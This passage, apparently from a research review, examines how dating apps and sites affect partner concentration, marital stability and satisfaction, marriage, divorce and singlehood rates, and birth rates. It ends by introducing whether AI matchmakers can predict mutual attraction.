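Both errors seem small, since the estimates held when the comparison students came only from colleges with almost no fraternity life. Büyükeren and colleagues also compared whole colleges and found that students outside fraternities and sororities gained more partners where membership was higher. At a college with average membership, the gain was only about 0.02 partners per student.

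So there is no sign that other students lost partners on average. But an average can hide losses among the least popular men, and the method misses any Tinder use that would have spread without fraternities and sororities. Across whole colleges, average mental health and reports of sexual assault did not clearly change, but chlamydia diagnoses still rose.

### Does the concentration carry over to relationships?

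If everyone has either one partner or none, the Gini coefficient for partners is the share of people who are single. A man with 500 admirers still has at most one partner. In a town of 100 heterosexual men and 100 heterosexual women, 60 couples leave 40 men and 40 women single, however unequal their likes were. The hierarchy may still affect who is in a couple and with whom, as in the example of Adam and Dana.

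Unequal attention could still leave more people single in two ways. A popular man could see several women at once, each of whom considers herself his partner or hopes to become one. People could also hold out for someone who would sleep with them but not settle down with them. Bruch and Newman's finding that people pursue partners more desirable than themselves makes this plausible, but most users also write to people closer to their own level, and the data don't go beyond messages.

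Büyükeren and colleagues found that Tinder's launch on college campuses did not change the share of fraternity and sorority members living with a partner, or significantly change the share in any relationship. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large fall relative to other students. Relationship problems among members did not clearly increase or decrease either.

These students were typically about 20, and only 11% lived with a partner. A man who does badly on apps at 20 may marry at 30, while someone who moves from partner to partner during those years may find it harder to settle down. The college survey did not follow the same people over time, so it cannot show which is more common.

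### Would limits on likes spread attention?

Some daters may prefer a platform that restricts choice. In the model by Halaburda and colleagues, such a platform appeals most to people with poor prospects elsewhere, because they gain more from facing fewer rivals than they lose from seeing fewer candidates. People with good prospects elsewhere prefer an unrestricted platform.

In *Effects of Market Size and Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Jessica Fong randomly varied what users of a dating platform learned about the number of men and women nearby. A 50% larger pool of potential partners made users 1% less likely to take part afterwards, according to *Online dating sites* (2024), a summary on phys.org. The effect is small, and Fong changed only what people knew, not how many candidates they could contact. Still, it suggests that daters are not simply drawn to the largest pool.

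Limiting how many likes each person can send could even concentrate attention further. Suppose 100 men rank 100 women in the same order, and each likes the top 50. Those 50 women get 100 likes each. If the app then limits each man to five likes and he uses them on his five favorites, five women get all the likes. The limit spreads attention only if men save their likes for women who might like them back. Bruch and Newman found that users who aimed highest sent the fewest messages and varied their targets less, which gives some reason to doubt that men would do this. But they did not test a limit, and people with limited likes may behave differently.

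Reducing uncertainty about who is interested may work better. In *Online Dating*, Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a platform where finding out whether someone liked you normally came at a cost. Users who got this information for free matched with people less similar to themselves. Some of them may previously have avoided approaching people who would have said yes.

A platform can also limit how often it shows its most popular users. This spreads attention more directly, since people cannot like a profile they never see. CoupLink's trial in Tokyo tested a similar approach by limiting women's expected mutual likes, but the extra likes that women received did not lead to more messages.

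## Are couples who met online as stable and as happy?

The best-known study of couples who met online, from 2013, found that their marriages were slightly happier than other marriages and less likely to end. Several later surveys found lower satisfaction among people who met online. The studies differ in when the couples met and in what the researchers measured. Some counted break-ups, while others asked people how satisfied they were, and a couple can be unhappy for years without separating.

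### A favorable survey paid for by eHarmony

For the 2013 study, a team led by University of Chicago psychologist John Cacioppo analyzed a survey of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. More than a third had met their spouse online. By the time of the survey, 5.96% of the marriages between people who met online had broken up, compared with 7.67% of the others, according to Scientific American's *Online Dating May Lead to Better Marriages*. Among people still married, those who had met online scored 5.64 for marital satisfaction and the rest scored 5.48, according to the University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages*.

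eHarmony commissioned the survey and paid the polling company Harris Interactive $130,000 to carry it out, as The Durango Herald reported. Cacioppo was a paid scientific adviser to eHarmony, and one of his co-authors had directed its research lab. The company agreed before the analysis that it would not affect publication, and independent statisticians oversaw the work. In Scientific American's *Meeting Your Spouse Online May Lead to A Better Marriage*, Cacioppo defended the arrangement by pointing out that governments had paid for very little research on love and marriage.

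The study's design is a bigger limitation than its funding. The oldest marriages had lasted only about seven years, so the study covers only early break-ups. It also leaves out couples who split up before marrying. People who had met online were more likely to have jobs and had higher incomes. The gap in marital outcomes remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, but Cacioppo acknowledged that these people might also have differed in personality or in how much they wanted a lasting marriage.

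Only about 45% of the online group had met through a dating site. The others had met on social networks, in chat rooms, in games and elsewhere. People who had met in virtual worlds, in bars or on blind dates had some of the least successful marriages.

### Couples followed over time

Researchers can study break-ups more reliably by recruiting couples who are together and checking later whether they still are. Rosenfeld (2017) did this in *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet*, using the first Stanford panel, a survey of 3,009 Americans who had partners in 2009, with four follow-ups by 2015.

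In these data, the gap in breakup odds between couples who had met online and other couples nearly disappeared once Rosenfeld adjusted for how long they had been together and a few other differences. Before the adjustment, couples who had met online had about two and a half times the odds of breaking up. But at the start they had been together for an average of 4.4 years, compared with 19.1 years for the other couples, and couples who have lasted that long rarely separate.

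A fairer comparison leaves out couples who met before 1995, when hardly anyone could have met online. This left 1,341 couples, of whom 407 broke up. Couples who met offline broke up at a rate of 7.3% a year. Rosenfeld estimated that the rate for online couples would have been 7.0% if they had otherwise been similar. His estimate of the odds ratio was 0.96, where 1 means no difference, and the true value could plausibly lie between 0.66 and 1.39. The panel data therefore rule out a doubling of the odds, but not an increase of a third. They are also consistent with the 2013 study, whose break-up figures imply an odds ratio of about 0.76.

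By 2015, fewer than half of the eligible people were still answering. Most of the others had left the polling company's panel, and Rosenfeld got much the same results when he reweighted the data to account for them.

He adjusted for marriage, comparing married couples with other married couples and unmarried couples with other unmarried ones. If meeting online helps people marry sooner, and marriage helps them stay together, this comparison leaves out that benefit.

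Couples who met on dating websites did marry sooner than couples who met offline. Among heterosexual couples who were unmarried in 2009, those from dating websites had about three times the odds of marrying in any given month. Of the couples who stayed together, half of those from dating websites had married within three to four years, while half of the offline couples took more than ten. This result relies on only 13 weddings among the dating-site couples, but Rosenfeld also found a difference, though a smaller one (an odds ratio of 1.8), in people's accounts of earlier years, which covered 814 weddings in all. Couples who had met elsewhere online did not marry significantly faster than offline couples.

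Dating sites may simply have attracted people who were ready to marry, as Rosenfeld acknowledges. One 41-year-old in the survey used a Christian website and got engaged two months after meeting their partner.

*Meeting online and family-related outcomes* (Danielsbacka, Tanskanen and Billari, 2020) used yearly interviews from 2008 to 2016 with 8,177 people in Germany born in 1971–1973, 1981–1983 or 1991–1993. In the two older groups, meeting online made no clear difference to whether couples separated. In the youngest group, the separation rate was about 6 percentage points higher among people who had met online, with a plausible range of 2 to 11 points. These estimates adjust for personality, relationship length and several other differences.

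The contrast between the age groups is uncertain, because the youngest group's result did not differ significantly from that of either of the older groups at the usual 5% level. The youngest people were also only about 15 to 17 at the first interview and in their early to mid-twenties at the last, so we can learn little about marriages from their result.

Most of the online couples had not met through dating services. In the final round of interviews, 13% of people with a new partner had met that partner through social networks or chat rooms, and 8% through dating services. Danielsbacka and colleagues suggest that the youngest group may have been looking for short-term relationships online. But childless people in this group who had met their partner online were more likely to want a child within two years, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

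### Lower satisfaction in recent surveys

Liesel Sharabi and Elizabeth Dorrance-Hall surveyed 923 married Americans, about half of whom had met their spouse through a dating site or app. Those who had met online reported less satisfying and less stable marriages, according to *Online dating's long-term effects on marital outcomes explored in recent study* (Dolan, 2023). The researchers measured stability by asking whether the spouses had thought about or suggested divorce, so the result does not show that more of these couples divorced. On average, both groups rated their marriages above the midpoint of the scale.

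The broadest recent survey, by Kowal and colleagues, covered 50 countries. They compared satisfaction only in relationships that began in 2010 or later. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 4.20 for people who had met online and 4.28 for people who had met offline, after adjusting for age, sex, social status and relationship length. People who had met online also scored slightly lower on intimacy, passion and commitment.

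Researchers often measure the size of such a gap with Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Kowal and colleagues report a d of 0.43 for satisfaction and 0.51 for commitment, and describe the gap in commitment as moderate.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of their results. Their regression gives a standardized coefficient of about 0.09 for satisfaction, which should measure almost the same thing as d. The plausible ranges, 0.36 to 0.50 for d and 0.02 to 0.16 for the coefficient, do not overlap.

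The smaller figure is much more believable. A gap of 0.08 points equals 0.43 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 0.19. But people could answer only in whole numbers, so an average of 4.28 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.45, which is what it would be if 72% answered 4 and 28% answered 5. The coefficient of 0.09 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is realistic for a five-point scale. The researchers may have got the high d by dividing by the variation in their model's predictions, which is much smaller than the variation in people's answers.

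If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had met their partner offline would be the more satisfied one about 62 times out of 100 with a d of 0.43, and about 53 times with a d of 0.09. The University of Stirling's headline, *Couples who meet online are less happy in love* (2025), is therefore true of the averages, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about any particular couple.

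### The couples who are missing

Kowal and colleagues questioned only people who were still with their partner. This creates survivor bias, because the data leave out couples who had separated, and those couples were probably less happy.

Suppose 100 couples meet online and 100 meet offline. In each group, 60 couples rate their relationship 5 and 40 rate it 3, so both groups average 4.2. Then 20 of the unhappy offline couples split up, but only 10 of the unhappy online couples do. The remaining offline couples average 4.5 and the remaining online couples 4.33. The online couples now look less happy because more of the unhappy ones stayed together. If more unhappy couples had split up in the online group than in the offline group, the online couples would look happier.

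Kowal and colleagues recognized this problem and weighted their data so that the two groups were similar in age, sex, social status and relationship length. The gap in satisfaction remained. But weighting can only make the couples who were still together more comparable, not supply answers from those who had separated.

Asking people about past marriages avoids part of the problem. *Relative Strangers* (Benson, 2021), written for the Marriage Foundation, a British organization that campaigns for marriage, used a survey of 2,027 people over 30 who had ever married, including those who had divorced. Among people who had married since 2000, 12% of those who had met online divorced within three years, compared with 2% of those who had met through family, friends or neighbors. At ten years, the figures were 20% and 15%, and the rate was highest among people who had met at work, at 24%.

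Benson found no significant differences at five, seven or ten years, and concluded that the extra risk fades. But the ten-year figures leave out everyone who married after 2010, so they partly describe different couples. The three-year comparison also included only about 100 people who had met online, so 12% is roughly a dozen divorces.

Kuang, Perelli-Harris and Berrington designed a much larger study of this kind, *How We Met*, using surveys from 14 European countries between 2020 and 2023. They look at people's first live-in relationships and treat marriage and separation as competing outcomes, because a couple who separate can no longer marry. They also test whether the difference between couples who met online and those who met offline has changed over time. Their 2025 conference abstract describes these methods but gives no results on marriage or separation.

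When Hwang and colleagues compared online and offline relationships within the same person's history, they found no significant difference in break-ups.

### Are swipe apps to blame?

Kowal and colleagues suggest that newer results may be less favorable because swipe apps encourage quick decisions based on looks. Adam Bode, one of the researchers, also told the University of Stirling that early users wanted lifelong partners, while modern users increasingly want casual relationships.

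The timing fits this explanation. All the couples in Rosenfeld's study had met by March 2009, before Tinder existed. He argued that harmful effects were unlikely to have appeared since then, because people could already find casual sex through sites such as Craigslist. His argument isn't very convincing, since apps made online dating common among people who had never used those sites.

The most direct test comes from Switzerland, where a 2018 government survey distinguished apps from dating websites. *The demography of swiping right* (Potarca, 2020) used the survey to study 3,245 people who had met their partner in the previous ten years, including 104 who had met through an app, 264 through a dating website and 125 elsewhere online. Potarca found no significant difference in satisfaction between app couples and offline couples. App couples who lived apart were more likely than similar offline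 couples to plan to move in together, which does not suggest they wanted something casual. However, they were less satisfied than couples living apart who had met through dating websites.

The table compares the satisfaction results by dividing each gap by the standard deviation. The Swiss figures are approximate because they use the standard deviation of the German answers, which were on the same scale from 0 to 10.

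| People who met online | Satisfaction compared with offline couples (standard deviations) | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 countries, relationships since 2010 | −0.09 | Yes |
| Germany, born 1991–1993 | −0.12 | No |
| Germany, born 1981–1983 | +0.03 | No |
| Germany, born 1971–1973 | −0.06 | No |
| Switzerland, dating apps | −0.08 | No |
| Switzerland, dating websites | +0.09 | Only at the 10% level |
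| Switzerland, elsewhere online | −0.14 | No |

The Swiss estimate for apps is nearly the same as Kowal and colleagues' estimate for 50 countries. They could distinguish theirs from zero because many more people in their survey had met online. So a study that reports no difference and a study that reports lower satisfaction may have found the same small gap. The Swiss estimates suggest that couples who met on websites may be happier than couples who met on apps, but this difference could be due to chance.

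The age patterns are at most weak evidence against the apps. If swiping were the main cause, the gap should be widest among young adults, who use the apps most, but in the 50 countries it was clearest among people older than about 32. In Germany, the youngest group did have the lowest estimate, though most people there who met online did so through social networks or chat rooms.

The second Stanford panel could provide a better test. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked its members about phone apps and followed them until 2022. They also asked 541 people without a partner about a past relationship, so the data include some couples who had already separated.

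The people who meet online may also have changed. In the 2013 American study, they had higher incomes than people who had met offline, while in the 50-country survey they had slightly lower social status. The two samples are too different to prove a change, but such a change could lower average satisfaction even if the technology had no effect.

Personality probably also explains some of the gap. When Danielsbacka and colleagues adjusted for personality, the gap in the youngest German group shrank from 0.37 to 0.26 points out of 10 and was no longer statistically significant.

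### Less similar partners and less support

Another explanation, suggested by Kowal and colleagues, is that people who meet online choose partners less like themselves, which could make it harder to agree on values or win their families' approval. The researchers could not test this because they had no information about people's partners.

Differences in race seem too small to explain the gap. Suppose online couples are 10 percentage points more likely to be of different races, about the difference Hwang and colleagues found in densely populated states. Mixed couples would then have to be 0.8 points less satisfied than other couples on a five-point scale to lower average satisfaction by 0.08 points. Differences in education or religion could add to the effect. But a study in the Journal of Marriage and Family found that online dating tends to bring together people who are closer in age, according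 to Dolan (2026), in *Dating apps tend to encourage age similarity rather than diversity*.

In Sharabi and Dorrance-Hall's survey, people who had met through online dating were more likely to feel that society looked down on how they had met, and they reported less approval from friends and family. The researchers attributed these couples' lower satisfaction and stability partly to these differences. But they asked about everything at the same time. Friends may disapprove of a marriage because it is unhappy, and an unhappy spouse may remember less support than there was.

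Benson thinks family and friends also help before the wedding, because they know things about a partner that a stranger can hide. This could explain early divorces, though the survey had no questions about it.

Experiments give clearer evidence that the stigma exists. In *Exploring Prejudice Toward Tinder* (2026), researchers varied whether a couple had met on Tinder, on Facebook or offline. Participants judged both online couples more negatively than the offline couple, and were more likely to think their relationship was based on physical attraction. How the couple met explained about 5% of the variation in these judgments. The experiment does not show whether such prejudice harms real couples.

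Stigma is also a poor explanation for why the results became less favorable over time, because prejudice should have weakened as meeting online became more common. Cacioppo told Scientific American in 2013 that meeting people online was no longer stigmatized, though that was probably too optimistic.

Junwen Hu and colleagues looked at whether couples talked about their relationship on social media, which may win them support. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that meeting through online dating was linked to less successful marriages only among couples who did not talk about their relationship there. Among unmarried couples, meeting this way was linked to more successful relationships, but only for those who did talk about it. This would make sense if public support helps couples who lack mutual friends. But happy couples may also be more willing to post about their relationship.

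### Too much choice?

Critics of online dating often cite choice overload, the idea that people with many options choose worse and are less happy with their choice. Rosenfeld retells a story from the internet critic Sherry Turkle about Danny, who left his girlfriend because he thought he could find someone more attractive online. He went on a few dates, liked none of the women better than his ex, and came to see the endless choice as "toxic".

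Much of the theory comes from research on shopping. In a well-known experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, a supermarket display offered customers either 6 or 24 jams to taste. With 6 jams, 30% of customers used a coupon to buy one, compared with 3% with 24.

Rosenfeld doubts that this applies to partners. People can do without jam more easily than without companionship. The experimenters also left out strawberry and raspberry, the most popular flavors, whereas a large dating site is useful because it helps people find the particular person they want. Other researchers who combined the published experiments on choice overload among shoppers found no overall effect.

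Dating sites offer far more candidates than chance meetings in an online game, so if choice overload did serious damage, couples from dating sites should do worse than couples who met in a game. But Rosenfeld found that couples from dating sites married faster, and in Switzerland their estimated satisfaction was slightly higher than that of couples who met offline or elsewhere online. This is evidence against a large effect, although the sites may also have attracted people who were especially keen to settle down.

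Kowal and colleagues suggest that people who have used dating platforms remain more aware of possible alternatives after they find a partner. But people who met their partners offline can also install dating apps, so if easy access to other partners weakens commitment, it may weaken theirs too. Both groups could then become less stable without a gap between them. To detect such an effect, researchers have to look at all couples in a place, for example by comparing county divorce rates.

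## Have platforms changed how many people marry, divorce or stay single?

A county can have fewer weddings without having more single people, because the number of people in couples also depends on how long couples last.

Suppose a single person has a yearly chance f of finding a partner, and a couple has a yearly chance b of splitting up. If a share p of the population is in a couple, then f × (1 − p) of the population pairs up during the year and b × p becomes single again. The share stops changing when these two flows are equal, which happens when

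p = f ÷ (f + b)

With f = 0.20 and b = 0.10, two-thirds of people are in a couple. If a dating platform makes people choosier and f falls to 0.15, the share drops to 60%. If the choosier people also form more stable couples, so that b falls to 0.075, the share returns to two-thirds, but people spend more time looking for a partner and stay longer with the one they find.

The share also takes time to adjust. In the example where only f falls, it drops from 66.7% to 65% in the first year. The married share adjusts more slowly. If 5% of unmarried people marry and 2% of married people divorce each year, the married share moves only about halfway to its new level in ten years. The effects of an app launched in 2012 may therefore still be growing.

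The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out deaths, young people reaching adulthood, and people who don't want a partner. But it shows why we can't tell from a study of marriages alone whether more people are single.

### Marriages and divorces in American counties

Ershov and colleagues collected marriage and divorce records from each state and compared a county's dating platform use in one year with its marriages and divorces in the next. Their instrument was platform use in surrounding counties, as in their work on who marries whom. The table shows their estimates for a 1% rise in use.

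| Whose use rises by 1% | Marriages, desktop | Marriages, mobile | Divorces, desktop | Divorces, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No clear change | −0.40% | +0.50% | −0.33% |
| People under 35 | +0.23% | −0.28% | No clear change | Fewer |
| People 35 and over | No clear change | −0.28% | +0.47% | No clear change |
| Users of LGBTQ+ platforms | No clear change | +0.009% | Fewer | No clear change |

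In the desktop period, younger people's use of dating sites led to more marriages, and older people's use led to more divorces. Ershov and colleagues suggest that older people were more likely to be married already and learned from dating sites that they had alternatives. Use of sites for casual dating accounts for the extra divorces, which fits this explanation.

In the mobile period, marriages fell as app use rose. This was true of use by both age groups, and of both casual apps and apps for people who want a relationship. But marriages rose with use of apps aimed at LGBTQ+ users. Doubling the use of these apps would raise total marriages by about 0.6%, which looks tiny because most marriages are between men and women. If one wedding in 50 were between partners of the same sex, and all the extra weddings were too, same-sex weddings would rise by about 31%. In the desktop period, divorces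 fell as use of LGBTQ+ sites rose, but this is harder to interpret because most states did not yet allow same-sex couples to marry.

The results for separate groups are less reliable than those for everyone, because most of them rest on an even weaker instrument.

### Why easier searching can mean fewer matches

Ershov and colleagues interpret their results with a model of searching on a dating platform. A user pays a small cost, mostly in time and effort, to look at a profile and another to like it. Two people match if they like each other, and only then do they learn how well they suit each other. They can stop there or keep searching. The researchers simulated three changes:

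| Change | Value of searching to the user | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pool | Rises, then falls | Falls |
| Lower search cost | Rises | Falls |
| Less noise in profiles | Falls | Falls |

A larger pool gives users more candidates but also more rivals and, beyond some point, more unsuitable profiles to go through. More informative profiles lead to fewer matches because users take fewer chances. When a profile contains little information, a user may like it in the hope of a pleasant surprise.

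The effect of search costs is easiest to see in a simpler model. Suppose a woman values the men she could meet at anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and any man she chooses says yes. If she can have a man she values at R, her expected gain from looking at one more is (100 − R)² ÷ 200. She should settle for him if that gain is no larger than the cost of looking.

If each look takes effort worth 8 points to her, she accepts any man worth at least 60 points, which is 40% of men. If the effort falls to 2 points, she accepts only men worth at least 80, which is 20%, so any given man has half the chance with her. But if the app also lets her look at four times as many men in a year, she finds a partner twice as fast. So f can rise even when the chance of a match per profile falls.

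The number of couples also depends on how many people look for a partner. If 40 of 100 single people use a platform and half of them find a partner, 20 people pair up. If 80 use it and 30% find a partner, 24 people pair up.

This makes the model hard to test with marriage records. Desktop sites brought all three changes, each of which lowers the chance of a match in the model, yet Ershov and colleagues found no fall in marriages in the desktop period. Swipe apps probably made profiles noisier, which should have raised the chance of a match, but the researchers found fewer marriages in the swipe-app period. They can explain both results by assuming that some forces outweighed others, and they acknowledge that the model's predictions for marriage and divorce are ambiguous.

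### Are these effects believable?

If marriages fall by 0.40% for each 1% rise in use, doubling use would reduce them by about 24%. The researchers' equation implies that a county with typical app use has about 37% fewer marriages than it would have with no apps.

By comparison, the marriage rate among unmarried American women fell by 59% between 1970 and 2024, according to figures collected in *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026). If the apps had caused a 37% fall, a further 35% fall would account for the rest. The apps would then have caused more than half of a 54-year decline in little more than a decade. National figures can't rule this out, because something else might have pushed marriages up at the same time. But it would have had to raise them by nearly 60% to cancel the apps' effect, and it's hard to think of anything that could have done so.

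The desktop result raises a similar problem. It implies that doubling the use of dating sites would increase divorces by about 41%, yet Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report that divorces per 1,000 married women fell from 22.6 in 1980 to 14.2 in 2024. The rate did rise among older women, more than doubling at ages 55 to 64 between 1990 and 2023, which fits the finding that older users' activity led to divorces. But Match.com opened only in 1995, and comparing two years so far apart can't show whether dating sites contributed.

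Without the instrument, a doubling of mobile use goes with less than 1% fewer marriages, and the true difference could be zero. With the instrument, the estimate is about 45 times as large. Ershov and colleagues think errors in their usage data may hide most of the effect in the simpler comparison. Random errors do shrink the estimate, but about 98% of the variation in recorded use would have to be error to explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Local conditions that affect both app use and marriage, such as unemployment, could also explain part of the gap.

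They also tried surrounding counties at other distances, up to 200 kilometers away, and found effects in the same direction. Those estimates were generally larger, so they regard their main ones as conservative. But the more distant counties were better predictors of local use, even though users of popular apps can see people only up to about 160 kilometers away. If use spread because apps show people from nearby counties, closer counties should be the better predictors. The pattern is what we would expect if regional trends were affecting dating and marriage over a wide area, in which case using more distant counties would not remove the bias.

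The fall in divorces in the mobile period is also difficult to explain. Ershov and colleagues suggest that fewer marriages lead to fewer divorces. This must be true eventually, but they measured both in the same year, and very few couples divorce within months of their wedding. If one married couple in 30 is newly married, a 0.40% fall in weddings would reduce the number of married couples by only about 0.013%, which is too little to produce a 0.33% fall in divorces. Either the apps also made existing marriages more stable, or something else reduced both marriages and divorces in these counties.

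Even if the mobile estimates are right, they imply little change in the share of people who are married. In the example with f = 0.20 and b = 0.10, doubling app use would lower f by 24% and b by 20%, and the share would fall only from 66.7% to 65.6%. The desktop estimate implies a larger drop, since a 41% rise in b alone would reduce the share to 58.6%.

Some of the missing marriages may only be delayed. A woman who marries at 33 instead of 30 reduces the count at first and adds to it later. The mobile data cover too short a period to tell postponed marriages from marriages that never happen.

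### Conflicting results from other studies

The early spread of home broadband seems to have increased marriage. Bellou (2015), in *The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates*, compared US areas that adopted broadband at different times and found that it raised marriage rates among people aged 21 to 30. Hwang and colleagues date the expansion she studied to 2000–2005. Her result is consistent with Ershov and colleagues' finding that desktop dating increased marriage among younger people. Some of the effect may not come from dating sites, though, as with Hergovich and Ortega's broadband data.

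In *Dating apps and marriage rates* (2026), Sunmi Jung and Lester Lusher used Google searches for Tinder to measure local exposure to the app, much as Hwang and colleagues did. According to Hwang and colleagues, Jung and Lusher found no effect on overall marriage rates but more divorce and separation. Both findings contradict Ershov and colleagues' average results for the mobile period.

The number of apps studied doesn't explain the conflict. Jung and Lusher studied one app and Ershov and colleagues combined many, but when Ershov and colleagues looked separately at casual apps, a group in which they included Tinder, they still found fewer marriages and no increase in divorces. The two teams also used different measures. Searches probably reflect curiosity and new users more than regular use, so they may pick up more of the people whose marriages an app could threaten.

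Büyükeren and colleagues found no effect on living with a partner in their college study. This is closer to Jung and Lusher's result, but the study provides little evidence about marriage because most of the students were too young.

Gina Potarca examined how the effect of meeting online on marriage differs by education in Germany, using yearly interviews from 2008 to 2019 with people aged 18 to 48 in heterosexual couples. According to Population Europe's *From Matching to Marriage*, men who had met their partner online were more likely to marry than men who had met theirs offline, whatever their education. Among women, this was true only of the highly educated. Highly educated women were less likely to marry than other women if they had met their partner offline, but more likely if they had met online.

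One reason was that highly educated women who met their partners online had found men who shared their views on marriage and gender roles. Such men may be hard to find among friends and colleagues. But women who wanted to marry may also have been more likely to look online, as in the American studies of faster marriage.

Potarca's results don't contradict the finding that apps reduce marriage, because her comparison starts with people who are already in couples. Suppose that 50 of 100 single people find a partner offline, and 20 of those 50 marry. If dating apps reduced the number who found a partner to 40, and 20 of those married, the marriage rate among people with partners would rise from 40% to 50%, but the number of married people would stay the same. To measure the full effect, a study would have to start with single people and include those who never find a partner.

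### The rise of single life began before the apps

Pew Research Center's *Share of U.S. adults living without a romantic partner has ticked down* counts people as unpartnered if they don't live with a spouse or partner, even if they have a boyfriend or girlfriend who lives elsewhere. The table combines its figures with earlier Pew figures that CBS News and The Baltimore Times reported. Because the figures come from separate analyses, differences of about a percentage point may not be real.

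| Year | Share of American adults not living with a partner |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 38% |
| 2007 | 39% |
| 2017 | 42% |
| 2019 | 44% |
| 2023 | 42% |

If couples split up at a constant rate, a 22% fall in f would raise this share from 38% to 44%. Ershov and colleagues' estimate for a doubling of app use is about that large. But they also found fewer divorces, which would cancel most of the effect.

The timing also suggests that the apps were not the main cause. The share of people aged 25 to 54 without a spouse or partner had been rising since 1990, when Pew put it at 29%, and it reached 38% by 2019, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Growing number of US adults living without spouse or partner, data shows* (2021). Pew attributed the increase mainly to falling marriage rates.

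The share of 40-year-olds who had never married rose from 6% in 1980 to 20% in 2010 and 25% in 2021, according to Pew figures cited by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo and by The Washington Times (2023). Fourteen of those 19 percentage points came by 2010, before Tinder existed. People who were 40 in 2021 were already about 31 when it launched.

The share of adults without a partner has fallen since 2019 in every age group. Dating app use peaked that year in Ershov and colleagues' data, so we would expect this decline in single adults if apps had been keeping people single. But the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation, since it disrupted dating, weddings and living arrangements.

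The apps can also directly influence only some single people, since most single adults in the Marquette poll had never used them. Users can affect non-users by pairing up with people non-users might have dated, or by staying available longer themselves, but the apps' effect on users would have to be large to explain much of a nationwide change.

### Education, income and housing

More schooling doesn't explain why more people reach 40 without having married, though it may delay marriage. Graduates are more likely than others to have married by that age, and the share of 40-year-olds with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 18% to 39% between 1980 and 2021. Other things being equal, this rise should have reduced the number of 40-year-olds who had never married.

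Income and work probably matter more than dating platforms. The Institute for Family Studies' *Mapping Marriage in America* used census data from 2020 to 2024 and found that local marriage rates were linked to income and employment in some age groups. This doesn't show which causes which, since people with steady jobs may find it easier to marry, but married people may also work more or move to richer places.

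Housing costs could keep couples from moving in together, which would raise Pew's count of unpartnered adults even if just as many people were dating. They explain the fall in births less convincingly. Myers and Hooper (2026) argue in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* that neither housing nor childcare costs readily explain why American births began to fall around 2007 and kept falling after the economy recovered. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo add that births began falling faster around the same time in rich countries with very different housing costs, incomes and family policies.

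### Phones without dating apps

In the United States, the number of births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell by 22% between 2007 and 2024. Myers and Hooper found evidence that smartphones contributed to this decline even before swipe apps appeared. Until February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with a contract from AT&T, whose mobile network did not cover the whole country. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where the network reached over 90% of residents with 1,399 where it reached under 10%.

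Between 2007 and 2011, the birth rate among 15- to 19-year-olds fell by about 26% in counties with broad coverage and 14% in those with little, according to KRDO. The counties with broad coverage were much more urban, so Myers and Hooper reweighted the others to make them comparable. They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5% to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller effects at older ages. Altogether, they attribute 33% to 52% of the fall in the birth rate over those four years to iPhone access. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet sell the iPhone, had no such effect.

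Myers and Hooper's estimates stop in 2011, and Tinder launched in 2012, so it can't have caused any of this. The estimated effect was also similar for married and unmarried women, which would be surprising if the main cause were a change in how single people find partners. Myers and Hooper point instead to less time spent with other people, more pornography and less sex. Their estimates don't show how much phones contributed to the larger fall since 2011.

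Hudson and Moscoso Boedo tried to explain the longer period with a model in which phones draw time away from the in-person contact that people need to form couples, stay together and have children. Between 2003 and 2024, the time 25- to 34-year-olds spent on games and computer leisure rose from 16 to 50 minutes a day. When the researchers kept the relative price of phones at its 2007 level in the model, the fall in fertility was 43% smaller. In a separate paper, *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026), they also attribute the fall in teenage births to less time together in person.

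The 43% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how people form relationships. The paper's direct estimate for marriage is hard to believe. It implies that full 4G coverage from age 18 to 25 lowered the share of women who ever married by 34 percentage points. The married share of all Americans aged 25 to 44 fell by only 10 points between 2003 and 2024, from 64% to 54%.

Other evidence weighs against a general effect of the internet or phones on births. Broadband helped highly educated women in Germany have the children they wanted, probably by making it easier to combine work and family, according to N-IUSSP's *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*. Follett notes in an article for the Cato Institute that most of Italy's fall in fertility came before smartphones.

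### How much could platforms explain?

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute about 70% of the fall in the number of children per American adult aged 25 to 44 to fewer people being married, and 30% to married people having fewer children. If dating platforms had caused a quarter of the fall in marriage, they would account for about 18% of the fall in children. This is a rough upper limit, and a generous one, because the marriage studies have conflicting results on whether platforms reduce marriage at all. The calculation also assumes that people who stayed single because of an app would otherwise have had as many children as married people do.

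Platforms could have caused at most the part of the rise in singlehood that came after they were widely used. Swipe apps can't explain the rise before 2012, and the only evidence that desktop sites reduced the number of couples is the uncertain divorce estimate. Most of the evidence is consistent with the apps having either slightly raised or slightly lowered singlehood. Gay men and lesbians are the most likely to have gained partners.

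Dating platforms' possible contribution to falling births is even smaller where couples are having fewer children. In Finland, people who already had a partner accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in first births since 2010, according to research cited by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo.

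## Can a machine predict which two people will suit each other?

Dating apps show people more candidates but, as Cheremukhin and colleagues argued, don't help them judge who would make a good partner. AI matchmakers are marketed as able to make that judgment, which requires predicting how two strangers will feel about each other once they meet. That is harder than predicting whether a user will like a profile.

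### Three parts of attraction

Suppose three women each go on a date with the same three men and rate them from 1 to 9.

| | Leo | Max | Noah | Average rating given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Hannah | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Iris | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Average rating received | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

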